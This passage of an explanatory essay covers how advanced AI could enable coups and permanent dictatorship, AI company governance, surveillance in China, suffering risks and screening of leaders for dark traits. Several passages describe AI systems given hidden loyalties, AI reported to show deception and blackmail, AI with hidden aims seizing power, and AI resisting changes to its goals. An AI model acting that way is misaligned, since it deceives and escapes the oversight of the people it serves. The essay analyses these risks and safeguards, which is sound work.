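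Exclusive access means a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else. The best systems are becoming more expensive to develop, so fewer companies may be able to build them, and a government could merge the remaining projects for security. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous.

Safety measures can add to this concentration. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to its own staff and selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. That was a sensible precaution, but it let one company decide who could use the model. Forethought worries that as models become more dangerous, even most employees will lose access, while chief executives and senior officials insist on keeping theirs. They could then give models hidden loyalties that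 nobody else had the means to detect.

### Why democracies are exposed too

Forethought argues that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing soldiers with machines could remove that protection even if the constitution and the voters stayed the same, so a long record without coups is less reassuring than it looks. The United States may be especially exposed because it leads in AI and would probably be among the first countries where a coup using machines was possible.

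Forethought names the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Amodei, who runs an AI company, also considers AI companies a danger, but he ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He argues that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious.

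A head of state already has an army but may need someone else's AI, while the head of an AI company lacks an army. It isn't obvious whether AI or an army is easier to acquire. Amodei's ranking may be right for today's companies but wrong for a company that had already automated its factories and much of its country's defence industry.

### Fewer people who can say no

If someone needs fewer people's help to take power, fewer people can stop a person they recognise as dangerous by refusing. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, any of whom could stop it, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the plot needs only three people, the chance is about 27%. A real plotter would choose people he expected to agree, so both figures are probably too high, but the chance of a refusal would still be lower with three people than with 20.

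This makes a coup easier for everyone, including well-meaning people who are sure they would govern better. It favours people with dark traits only if those who can now refuse to help are more likely to refuse them than to refuse others. In the earlier five-round example, people with high dark traits were twice as likely as others to get through each of four rounds, but colleagues who knew them well held them back in the fifth. If AI let everyone skip the fifth round, people with high dark traits would be 16 times as likely as others to reach the top, instead of four times, and would make up about 25% of leaders, instead of 7% to 8%.

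AI could also let people skip a round in which ruthlessness helps, such as a struggle among generals. Malevolent people's advantage would then fall from fourfold to twofold, and their share of leaders to about 4%. Nobody knows which of these rounds AI would remove first.

Advanced AI would make some personal weaknesses less of an obstacle to seizing power. Someone who loses his temper or turns on his friends now has trouble holding a conspiracy together, but with obedient AI he would need few allies. Charm and skill at manipulating people would be somewhat less useful for the same reason, and willingness to go through with seizing power would matter more.

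Forethought points out that a successful plotter could replace even his closest supporters with AI afterwards, so anyone who joined him hoping to restrain him later would probably be disappointed. Franz von Papen made a similar mistake when he joined Hitler's government expecting to restrain him.

Forethought also expects that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Removing those opportunities could prevent most attempts. The people who still tried would be unusually determined, and a larger share of them might well have dark traits.

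### Removing the head of an AI company

If heads of AI companies could become as powerful as heads of state, it matters who can dismiss them. The rules for dismissal differ a good deal between companies, and they are not evidence about any company head's character.

Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors, which chooses and oversees the chief executive. Anthropic has given part of the shareholders' role to a five-member trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public. The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to act through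 the directors it chose.

Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, through one special share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so none controls it alone. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, a chief executive with both groups' support would be very hard to remove.

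The arrangement will change when most of the founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve three-year terms that end at different times. This would slow down anyone trying to take over the board, whatever their intentions. The rules are now in use at a listed company, since *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes trading in its shares on 20 November 2026.

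SpaceX, which makes the Grok AI models as well as rockets, gives one person much more control. Under the charter it filed in May 2026, Elon Musk would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity, according to Fortune (2026). Only the holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* reports that he will control those shares, so in effect he could be removed only if he voted for it.

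An American president has no such veto. The House of Representatives can impeach him by a simple majority, and he loses office if two thirds of the senators present vote to convict. Most chief executives are easier to remove, since a board can usually dismiss them at any time and for almost any reason. But a president has to win re-election after four years and can be elected only twice, while chief executives face no such limit and the public has no vote on them. Amodei himself thinks that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies.

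Employees can sometimes override a formal decision about who leads them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Their threat worked because the company needed them. If AI did their jobs, employees would lose the power to reinstate a leader or force one out.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

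The best evidence from existing technology concerns local unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. It found that police agencies bought more of this AI in the quarter after unrest in their area. Officials evidently expected it to help control unrest, though they could have been wrong.

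Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that favours unrest raised the likelihood of unrest less where the police had already bought more AI. They used weather because officials can't control it. Simply comparing places with more and less police AI wouldn't show whether it works, because the police buy it where they expect trouble.

An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and the same increase in a combined measure of AI and surveillance cameras reduced it by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that places with more AI were simply better governed.

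The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to about a half. The earlier purchases of police AI, unlike the weather, were not random, so places that bought more may have had something else in common that limited unrest. The results also concern local unrest, and a government with fewer local protests isn't necessarily harder to overthrow. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

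Another finding bears more directly on the argument about dependence. Police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some officers who might have had to face a crowd and could have refused to act against it. The police still needed plenty of people, including some to interpret the software's output.

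Police spending also helped the industry develop. Firms that won their first police contract in an area with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. An autocracy may therefore get better tools of control partly because it faces unrest.

### AI's share of the work at AI companies

AI companies are starting to need fewer people for some tasks too. Amodei says AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and may be only a year or two from building its own successor without human help. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of its new code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

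These are the company's own figures, and writing code is only part of the work. People can still decide what to build and check the results. The change matters for coups because engineers are most likely to notice a hidden loyalty and report it. So far there is evidence that AI is taking over their tasks, but it is only a forecast that this will let an executive escape their scrutiny.

Some of the outside scrutiny is voluntary. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and fierce competition would give it a reason to do so just when it was under the most pressure to automate its research.

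### How AI could strengthen the checks

AI could also make power harder to seize, though the evidence for this is no better. If several companies had systems of similar quality, each could help check the others. Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several independent developers for this reason. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three do so is only 0.1%. But if all three use the same company's AI to design their systems, one hidden loyalty could spread to all of them, and the risk could be close to 10%. Honest suppliers also help only if their systems act against the disloyal ones, because small forces have carried out successful coups while the rest of the army did nothing.

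Amodei doubts that such a balance would last, since each generation of AI can help build the next and the leading country may pull further ahead. He adds that even a stable balance between countries could leave each government free to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with.

AI that refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than soldiers, who have careers and families to fear for. But copies of the same system would probably all refuse or all obey, whereas in a human army at least a few people are likely to refuse. The law can also be a poor guide, since a machine that followed it would have obeyed Hitler's cabinet once parliament had given the cabinet power to make laws. Forethought acknowledges that it isn't clear what AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and that people may not trust weapons to make such judgements.

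An AI system that can read millions of documents would help a secret police, but it would also help a legislature or court see what the government is doing. Forethought proposes that developers keep records of how people use powerful AI, and that the systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. Other institutions would have to insist on these safeguards before a ruler was strong enough to stop them.

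An autocrat may also be afraid to rely on AI. In the economists' model of dictators and viziers, a ruler avoids able subordinates because they are better at betraying him, and very capable AI poses the same problem. Its makers may have given it a hidden loyalty, or an enemy may hack it. It may also develop aims nobody intended, and Amodei reports that AI models have already shown deception and blackmail. Few rulers could check a system themselves, so they would depend on engineers, who would gain some of the power generals have now.

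Forethought warns that a coup could succeed with AI that had hidden aims of its own, and that the AI might then take power from the person who used it. Fear of this would restrain cautious rulers more than reckless ones. A ruler who expected his colleagues to depose him might decide that untested AI was the smaller risk.

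## Why is AI-enabled rule by such a leader treated as a suffering risk?

A ruler who no longer needed helpers and could not lose office would be free to do almost anything he wanted. Most of what people want doesn't require anyone to suffer, but writers on suffering risks worry about the few rulers who would want suffering for its own sake and the larger number who would cause it without caring.

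### Why extinction is a separate concern

Extinction would end suffering, so a suffering risk requires survivors, or at least minds of some kind that can feel pain. Shelters that helped humanity survive a nuclear war would not stop a sadist from ruling the survivors, and would slightly raise the risk of such rule by making it more likely that people survived.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts suffering risks by cause. Someone may cause the harm deliberately or as a by-product of pursuing another goal, or it may happen without anyone acting, as much wild animal suffering does. According to the guide, the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

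An indifferent ruler loses little by ending the suffering he causes, so he is less worrying than a ruler who wants it. If he runs his mines with forced labour because it costs less than machines, other countries could pay him the difference, or better machines could make forced labour pointless. A ruler who wants the miners to suffer would refuse the money, and better technology would only help him hurt more people.

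In their work on fanaticism, Althaus and his co-authors expect deliberate harm to make up a larger share of all harm as technology improves. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, and once people can prevent most accidents, what happens depends more on what the powerful want. Factory farming is a counterexample, since new technology greatly increased suffering that nobody wanted.

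*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines sadism as wanting more suffering to exist for its own sake, whether always or only in certain circumstances. This includes someone who wants traitors to suffer because he thinks they deserve it, even if he would hate to watch, so a questionnaire that measures only enjoyment of suffering would not identify him as a sadist.

### Sadism with nobody to restrain it

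In Althaus and Baumann's worst case, nobody can restrain a permanent dictator's sadistic tendencies. If he had obedient AI, he would not need willing torturers and guards. If he could also run copies of people's minds on computers, his victims' suffering might continue after they died.

An experiment by Buckels and colleagues suggests that sadists differ from other people with dark traits. Participants could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* reports that only the sadists turned up the noise when they realised that the opponent would not fight back. Only the sadists were willing to complete a tedious counting task for the chance to deliver a blast. When cruelty was easy, however, people with the other dark traits were cruel too, according to the Association's *Everyday Sadism*.

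The finding about easy cruelty may matter more here, because if AI made cruelty effortless, a callous or narcissistic ruler who isn't a sadist might still hurt people on a whim. But a burst of noise in a laboratory is much milder than torture, and the experiment can't show who would inflict worse harm.

A ruler's enjoyment of cruelty is also limited, because he has only so many hours a day to watch people suffer. If Speer was right, Hitler watched one film many times, which required no new victims. AI might produce convincing footage without any victims, though some sadists would want to be certain that the suffering was real. To cause suffering on a vast scale, a ruler would have to want as much of it as possible, including suffering he would never see. Such a wish is much stranger than a taste for cruelty, and the biographies of Hitler, Stalin and Mao are poor evidence that any of them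 had such a wish.

### Punishment that never ends

Belief in deserved punishment lacks this limit. Someone who thinks that all traitors or unbelievers ought to suffer won't be satisfied by watching a few of them suffer. He wants their suffering because he considers it just, and he is dangerous because of ideological fanaticism rather than a dark trait.

Most people think some wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Even the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his compassionate view of human nature, opens his book *Behave* with his fantasy of Hitler in agony. Ordinary people usually want only a few offenders to suffer, and not forever. Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanaticism can remove both limits, because a fanatic may regard everyone who disagrees with him as irredeemably evil.

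To find out how common such wishes are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They counted respondents who agreed that hell should exist and that someone should create it if necessary, and who also answered "forever" to one question and a share of at least 1% to another. These respondents made up 11% to 14% of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

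These figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence of what anyone would do, because agreeing with an abstract statement is much easier than ordering torture. The online samples also did not represent their countries, about two thirds of the respondents did not meet the criteria, and many people contradicted themselves between questions.

Religion can't fully explain why people endorse eternal punishment, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Sadism can't fully explain it either, because wanting hell created had a correlation of only 0.25 with sadism, and of 0.26 to 0.37 with several measures of fanaticism. A test for dark traits would therefore miss many people who endorse eternal punishment.

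Althaus and his co-authors doubt that a fanatic with superhuman AI would learn that his beliefs were false, because he may want AI to make his doctrine come true instead of testing it. In their most extreme example, a sycophantic AI builds the heaven and hell that the ruler's scripture describes. They stress that this would misread religion. As far as they know, no serious theologian has advocated creating a hell, and Christianity and Islam both leave that judgement to God. They also expect secular versions, with "counterrevolutionaries" in place of sinners.

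### Threats between powerful rulers

Suppose two rulers each control a large part of the world, and one threatens to torture prisoners unless the other gives up territory. He would rather not carry out the threat, but if his rival refuses, he may do it anyway so that people believe his next one. He would then be causing suffering deliberately, though only as a means to something else. Callousness and Machiavellianism both make such a threat more likely.

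Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to make more threats and to bargain less peacefully. They cite a study in which people higher in dark triad traits made more use of hard tactics at work, including threats of punishment. Office threats are a long way from hostage-taking between states, but a simple calculation shows why character could matter. Let *q* be the chance that the other side gives in, *G* what the threatener gains if it does, and *C* what carrying out the threat would cost him. The threat is worth making if

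*qG* > (1 − *q*)*C*

If a ruler would lose three times as much by carrying out a threat as he hopes to gain from making it, he needs a better than 75% chance of success for the threat to be worthwhile. This loss, *C*, is lower for a ruler who feels no guilt. For a sadist who would enjoy carrying out the threat, *C* could be negative, in which case he would benefit even if the threat failed.

However, a known sadist would be a poor extortionist, because his rival has little reason to give in if the torture is likely to go ahead anyway. The most dangerous person in such a conflict may be someone ruthless enough to carry out a threat but reliable enough to withdraw it once his rival gives in.

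It isn't clear that any of this will happen. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Tobias Baumann considers large-scale threats very unlikely to materialise.

### Suffering that nobody wants

People built factory farms to produce cheap meat, and the animals' suffering is a side effect. The world's meat industry killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, up from around 10 billion in 1970. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a civilisation spread across space might similarly exploit digital minds for large computations or detailed simulations of evolution, causing suffering as a side effect.

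Factory farms grew up in democracies full of people who like animals, so large-scale suffering doesn't require a callous ruler. But such a ruler would make reform less likely, because he wouldn't accept even the small extra cost that many people would accept to spare their workers pain.

Recklessness could also cause a disaster. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people in charge of an AI project to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, and so to build AI they can't control. The relevant trait is the appetite for risk that often comes with psychopathy. Any suffering would be incidental, and the link to suffering is weak because an AI with alien aims might kill everyone. Survivors or digital minds could still suffer if the AI used them as tools, threatened to hurt them in a conflict with another AI, or had almost the right goals with one terrible mistake. Competition can also push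 kind people to take the same risks.

Better control over AI would reduce accidents but not deliberate cruelty. If a sadist ordered an AI to torture people and it obeyed, the AI would be working as he intended.

### How long and how many

Lock-in would prevent the kind of recovery that followed the reign of the pharaoh Akhenaten. In the fourteenth century BC, he tried to replace Egypt's many gods with one, the sun disc Aten. He built monuments to Aten and tried to erase the names of other gods. After his death, the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments.

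The Center on Long-Term Risk explains how AI could make a dictator's rule outlast him. An AI system that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because a later version with different goals would stop pursuing it. If the system served a dictator's wishes and no rival could defeat it, it might keep carrying them out after his death.

Digital minds could raise the number of victims, because whoever controlled the computers they ran on could copy them as easily as files. Such a mind would be either a copy of a human brain or something new. Nobody has shown that a digital mind could suffer, though some theories of consciousness imply that it could. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the idea philosophically controversial.

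Rulers' beliefs about whether digital minds can feel would also affect what they did. A sadist who thought that digital minds felt nothing would have no reason to torment them, but an indifferent ruler who thought the same might put billions of them to work, which would do far more harm if both rulers were wrong.

Lock-in and digital minds could greatly increase the amount of suffering a cruel dictator causes. A dictator who torments 10 million people for 20 years causes 200 million years of suffering. If lock-in let the same cruelty continue for 1,000 years, with new generations replacing those who died, the total would be 50 times as large. If a billion digital minds were tormented for 1,000 years, it would be 5,000 times the original figure. Even with only a 10% chance that such minds can suffer, the expected total would be 500 times that figure. Moderate doubts about digital sentience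 therefore make little difference if the assumed population is large enough, but that population is a guess.

### A chain of probabilities

*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists what would have to happen for a malevolent person to cause a catastrophe with artificial general intelligence (AGI), but gives no probabilities. AGI must be developed, and the malevolent person must build it, steal it, or gain authority over the people who have it. The AGI must then adopt that person's aims and not be overpowered straight away by another AI.

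Buhler's list covers catastrophes in general, including extinction. For suffering caused by a sadist, one can write a shorter chain:

expected suffering = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃ × *P*₄ × scale

*P*₁ is the chance that someone uses AI to gain lasting control. *P*₂ is the chance that this person is a sadist, *P*₃ the chance that a sadist in that position would cause suffering on a vast scale, and *P*₄ the chance that the victims are capable of suffering. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

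If the four probabilities are 2%, 2%, 25% and 50%, which are invented values, their product is 1 in 20,000. If the outcome would cause a trillion years of suffering, the expected total is 50 million years. This is as bad, in expectation, as a 25% chance of a dictator who torments 10 million people for 20 years. But someone who overestimated each probability threefold would get an answer 81 times too high.

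Estimates of the risk vary widely. Stephen Clare, in an article for 80,000 Hours, put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks there is perhaps a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a sizeable part of humanity's future and cause vast suffering there. The estimates cover different outcomes, which explains much of the gap. A regime could do enormous harm without ruling everyone.

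The same arithmetic shows how a rare sadist can account for most of the expected suffering. Suppose someone has already gained lasting control, and there is an 80% chance that he is an ordinary ruler who causes 1 unit of suffering, an 18% chance that he is callous and causes 10 units, and a 2% chance that he is a sadist. These numbers are invented, and only the harm a sadist would do changes in the table.

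| Suffering a sadist would cause | Expected suffering, all rulers | Sadists' share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 2.8 | 7% |
| 100 units | 4.6 | 43% |
| 1,000 units | 22.6 | 88% |
| 10,000 units | 202.6 | 99% |

The chance of getting a sadist is 2% in every row, so whether sadists are a minor concern or nearly the whole problem depends on how much suffering they are assumed to cause. It also depends on how much callous rulers are assumed to cause. If callous rulers caused 1,000 units, for example by exploiting digital workers, sadists who also caused 1,000 units would account for only 10% of the total.

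Baumann's essay considers more generally how much of expected future suffering comes from the worst outcomes. He models suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well people cooperate and what the powerful value. This gives a lognormal distribution, in which a few outcomes can be far worse than the rest. By the standard formula, the worst 1% of outcomes account for about 9% of expected suffering if the distribution's spread, σ, is 1, 37% if it is 2 and 75% if it is 3. Nobody knows which value fits the future. Baumann concludes that experience with wars, disasters and crime gives only moderate support for concentrating on worst cases, and recommends devoting a significant share of resources to them and the rest to other outcomes.

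Even if the worst 1% of futures does dominate, sadistic dictators need not be the main cause. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* gives the example of a large collection of American English in which 135 words, a tiny part of the vocabulary but far more than a handful, make up half the text. The worst futures could likewise have many causes, including some that nobody has thought of.

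### Would such a ruler really want suffering?

Few dictators seem to have sought power mainly to hurt people. Most of the killing under Stalin and Mao appears to have served political or ideological ends, even if they took pleasure in some of it. People who worry about sadism can reply that one exception would be enough if his rule became permanent. They can add that a ruler's taste for cruelty could have little influence while he was fighting for survival but matter more once he had resources to spare. These arguments show that the danger is possible, but they give no reason to think it likely.

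Many people who seek power may want status rather than other people's pain. A narcissist wants admiration, and AI could flatter him without harming anyone. But some people feel important only if others are beneath them, and D, the proposed core of the dark traits, includes hurting others to feel superior. A ruler like that might keep his subjects poor and humiliated, though it is less clear why he would want them in constant agony.

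Fanatics may well be worse than psychopaths, because selfish people can run out of things to want, while someone who thinks the whole universe must obey his doctrine can't. Althaus and his co-authors make this point, and see fanaticism and malevolence as overlapping dangers that both deserve attention. They also argue that fanatics are harder to bargain with because they treat compromise as betrayal. If they are right, there is still good reason to fear one-person rule with AI, but dark traits are a smaller part of that reason.

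A ruler made secure by AI that could detect every plot would also have less use for terror, since he would gain little by torturing suspects or making an example of them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would bring back purges like Stalin's. But a ruler who wants suffering for its own sake would have less reason to hold back, because he would no longer fear revolt or revenge. And a sufficiently suspicious ruler might keep using terror because he never felt secure, however good his AI was.

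### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm can seem to justify almost anything. If a 1 in 20,000 chance of a trillion years of suffering deserves attention, then so does a 1 in 20 million chance of a thousand times as much, and anyone can win the argument by imagining something worse. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it worth believing in God.

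One reply compares preparing for this risk to insuring a house, which is sensible even though a fire is unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, while nobody has any record of AI-enabled dictatorships.

Another reply is that people may reasonably be averse to risk and give the worst cases more weight than an average would. Richard Pettigrew describes arguments for this view in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*. The same arguments equally allow others to give the worst cases less weight, so they can justify a person's worry about suffering risks but can't show that everyone should share it.

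Some also doubt that anyone can foresee how today's actions will affect the distant future. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that it is enough to predict which lasting state the world will enter, such as a permanent dictatorship or a free society. That is easier, though it may still be hard to tell which states would lead to more suffering.

The chain of probabilities is therefore more useful for finding the assumptions that matter than for ranking this danger against others. For instance, learning whether digital minds can suffer might change the estimate more than learning exactly how many rulers are sadists.

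### What depends on one's ethics

Permanent rule by a sadist would be horrific by ordinary moral standards. Althaus and Baumann argue that keeping malevolent people out of power is probably good on almost all moral views. This is plausible partly because such people might also start wars or build AI recklessly, which would worry even someone who cared only about extinction.

Ethics makes a bigger difference to priorities. Suppose that a person who weighs happiness and suffering equally values a good future at 100, extinction at 0 and a future of vast suffering at −100. If the chance of extinction is 5% and the chance of vast suffering is 1 in 10,000, removing the risk of extinction is worth 5 and removing the risk of vast suffering is worth only 0.02. This person should regard extinction as the much larger problem if these invented numbers are roughly right.

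Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. If a person gives suffering 1,000 times the weight, the terrible future counts as −100,000, and removing the risk of it is worth about 10. Removing that risk then takes priority over preventing extinction. Strict negative utilitarians don't need this multiplier because they give absolute priority to preventing intense suffering.

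A more moderate view, known as the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On this view, extinction is still a tragedy for the people who die, but the absence of future happy people is no loss. Preventing vast suffering can then take priority over preventing extinction, even without giving suffering far more weight than happiness.

All of these sums compare only the sizes of the problems and leave out how much one more person could achieve by working on them. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that few people work on suffering risks, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might still choose to work on them.

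Even giving suffering very strong priority doesn't settle whether humanity should survive. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Andreas Mogensen's paper *The weight of suffering* discusses a theory on which humanity's survival would almost certainly make the population of all lives worse. It notes that other considerations could still favour survival, such as the meaning that humanity's future gives to people's lives now.

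### How reducing sadists' power might backfire

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* warns that trying to reduce sadists' power could make matters worse, even though the aim looks obviously good because almost every moral view condemns a sadistic ruler. Unless something changes, it seems very unlikely that anyone would ever create suffering on a vast scale out of sadism. Research and campaigns against the danger might make it more likely by spreading the very ideas they are meant to fight.

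Successfully reducing sadists' influence could also have bad side effects. Sadists may have other traits that lead them to destroy themselves or lose control of the future, so reducing their influence might leave a larger number of powerful actors in the long run, with more opportunities for conflict between them. There may also be unforeseen effects.

The worry about side effects is too speculative to guide anyone, since it would count against almost anything that helped civilisation survive. The worry about spreading ideas is more practical, because a detailed public description of what a sadist could do with AI might give somebody ideas. Nobody has to mention torture to make rules that stop any single person from controlling an army of machines.

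## Could dangerous leaders be screened out or held in check?

A country can try to keep malevolent people out of power, or it can limit power so that a malevolent leader does less damage. Screening requires a test that good liars can't fool, and nobody has one yet. Limiting power avoids this problem, but the country has to set the limits before a leader is strong enough to refuse them.

### Questionnaires and good liars

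Most measures of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews, so they depend on honest answers. In an experiment described in *Challenging response latencies in faking detection*, most participants had no trouble faking high or low scores on scales of extraversion and enjoyment of thinking when told to do so. The acceptable answer to a question about hurting people is at least as easy to guess.

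Some questionnaires include items meant to expose people who make themselves look too good. One 154-item measure of psychopathic traits has 13 of them, such as "I've never desired to hurt someone". But a careful liar can avoid suspicion by admitting to a few small faults, and a very gentle person might sincerely agree with such an item. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* describes an experiment that looked for signs of faking in how people moved a computer mouse. Participants answered once honestly and once as if applying for a job they wanted. Even a method that caught these volunteers might not catch someone who has practised seeming kind for decades.

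Computers can also look for dark traits in the words people choose. In *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language*, word-based scores correlated at 0.35 with self-reported narcissism and psychopathy, but at only 0.19 with Machiavellianism. Even a correlation of 0.35 means that one measure accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Newer language models may do better, but a candidate who can fake a questionnaire can also choose his words to hide these traits, or hire someone to write for him.

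### Asking people who know the candidate

Althaus and Baumann suggest asking a candidate's colleagues and former associates about him, or hiring private investigators. This is harder to cheat, because he would have to control what many people say about many years of his life. But he may have charmed some of them, he could bribe or threaten others, and his enemies could lie.

They compare such checks to an American top-secret security clearance. Investigators interview the applicant's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, read medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph (lie-detector) test. People accept this intrusion because the stakes are high. However, an American president doesn't need a clearance, since access to secrets comes with the office. Clearances can also miss good liars. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to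 Moscow.

Another approach is to test people without their knowledge. Some police forces do this to their own officers, for instance by having someone hand in a wallet full of cash. A presidential candidate expects people to be watching, so such tests would probably work better on junior officials who might rise later.

### Brain scans

Althaus and Baumann hope that brain measurements will be harder to fake. A scan might show that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when they see another person in pain. They admit that this would take a lot of scientific progress and that they haven't studied it in detail.

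The research so far gives little reason to expect a usable test soon. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, wrote that two decades of brain imaging had not yet produced a clear picture of the disorder. They pooled 25 studies of brain activity and found that psychopathy was associated with more activity during tasks, mainly in regions that overlap with a network usually active when the mind wanders. This average difference between groups can't be used to identify individuals with psychopathy.

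The evidence that psychopaths' brains differ in structure is weaker and less consistent than it looks in reviews. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) found that about 64% of the 791 results in 38 original studies showed no significant link with psychopathy. Such results made up only 9% of those mentioned in 45 reviews of this research. They argue against using this literature to draw conclusions about psychopaths' brains, especially in court.

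Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neuroscientists have pinpointed a potential biological signature for psychopathy*, one told PsyPost that a link between psychopathy and brain thickness could complement self-reports in forensic evaluations, though he urged caution and more research. The link was the same in men who had abused their partners and in other men, which is encouraging for a test meant to find people without a criminal record. But researchers can only build a brain test by scanning people whose traits they already know, and Althaus and Baumann point out that diagnosed psychopaths are probably unlike the disciplined people who most need to be found.

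### When most alarms are false

Even a good test would wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and that a test flags 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 malevolent candidates and 98 others, so only about 14% of the 114 people flagged would be malevolent.

In general, let *p* be the share of candidates who are malevolent, *c* the share of those whom the test catches, and *f* the share of other people it flags. The proportion of flagged people who really are malevolent is

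*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 9% of candidates are malevolent, as in the earlier example where dark traits made people five times as likely to reach the top, the share of flagged candidates who are malevolent rises to about 44%. More than half of those flagged would still be innocent. The 80% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate are invented, and no existing test is that accurate.

The test looks better when judged by the people who pass. In the first example, 4 of the 886 who pass are malevolent, or about 0.5%, compared with 2% of everyone tested. An employer with plenty of good applicants might willingly turn away 98 decent people to get that reduction, but a party with only three plausible candidates for prime minister would find it much harder to risk losing a decent one.

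A flag could also lead to a second test instead of a ban. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 57% of those who failed both would be malevolent. But 36% of malevolent candidates would pass at least one test and avoid a ban. The mistakes would probably also be related, since a candidate who charms colleagues may also charm the investigator.

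The most dangerous candidates are the most likely to beat the test. If it caught just 20% of malevolent people, their share among those who passed would fall only from 2% to 1.8%. The malevolent people who passed could also cite their results as evidence of good character if anyone doubted them.

Althaus and Baumann think that a trusted test could still give people shared evidence of a leader's malevolence, which private suspicion can't. Many people suspected early on that Hitler and Stalin were malevolent, but saying so was dangerous, and others could dismiss the charge as slander. If a test result were public, each doubter would know that everyone else had seen it too. This might help ministers who want to stop a colleague but don't dare to ask one another. But it would work only if people trusted the test, and they would not have much trust in one that is wrong about most of the people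 it flags.

### Psychiatry as a political weapon

From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet psychiatrists declared many dissidents insane and locked them in hospitals. One common diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", whose symptoms could be as mild as a desire to reform society. In 1969, a panel in Tashkent found Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had criticised the government, to be sane. A second panel in Moscow then declared him mentally ill, and he spent years in psychiatric hospitals. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the Soviet Union found no mental illness.

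A government that wanted to discredit an opponent might find "psychopath" an even more convenient label, because the most dangerous psychopaths supposedly look normal. It could treat a popular opponent's kindness as proof that he was hiding his real character.

The Goldwater rule deals with a different abuse, in which psychiatrists judge politicians they have never met. It would not prevent screening that a candidate agreed to. But a dangerous candidate could refuse, and the rule would then bar members of the American Psychiatric Association from diagnosing the candidate publicly.

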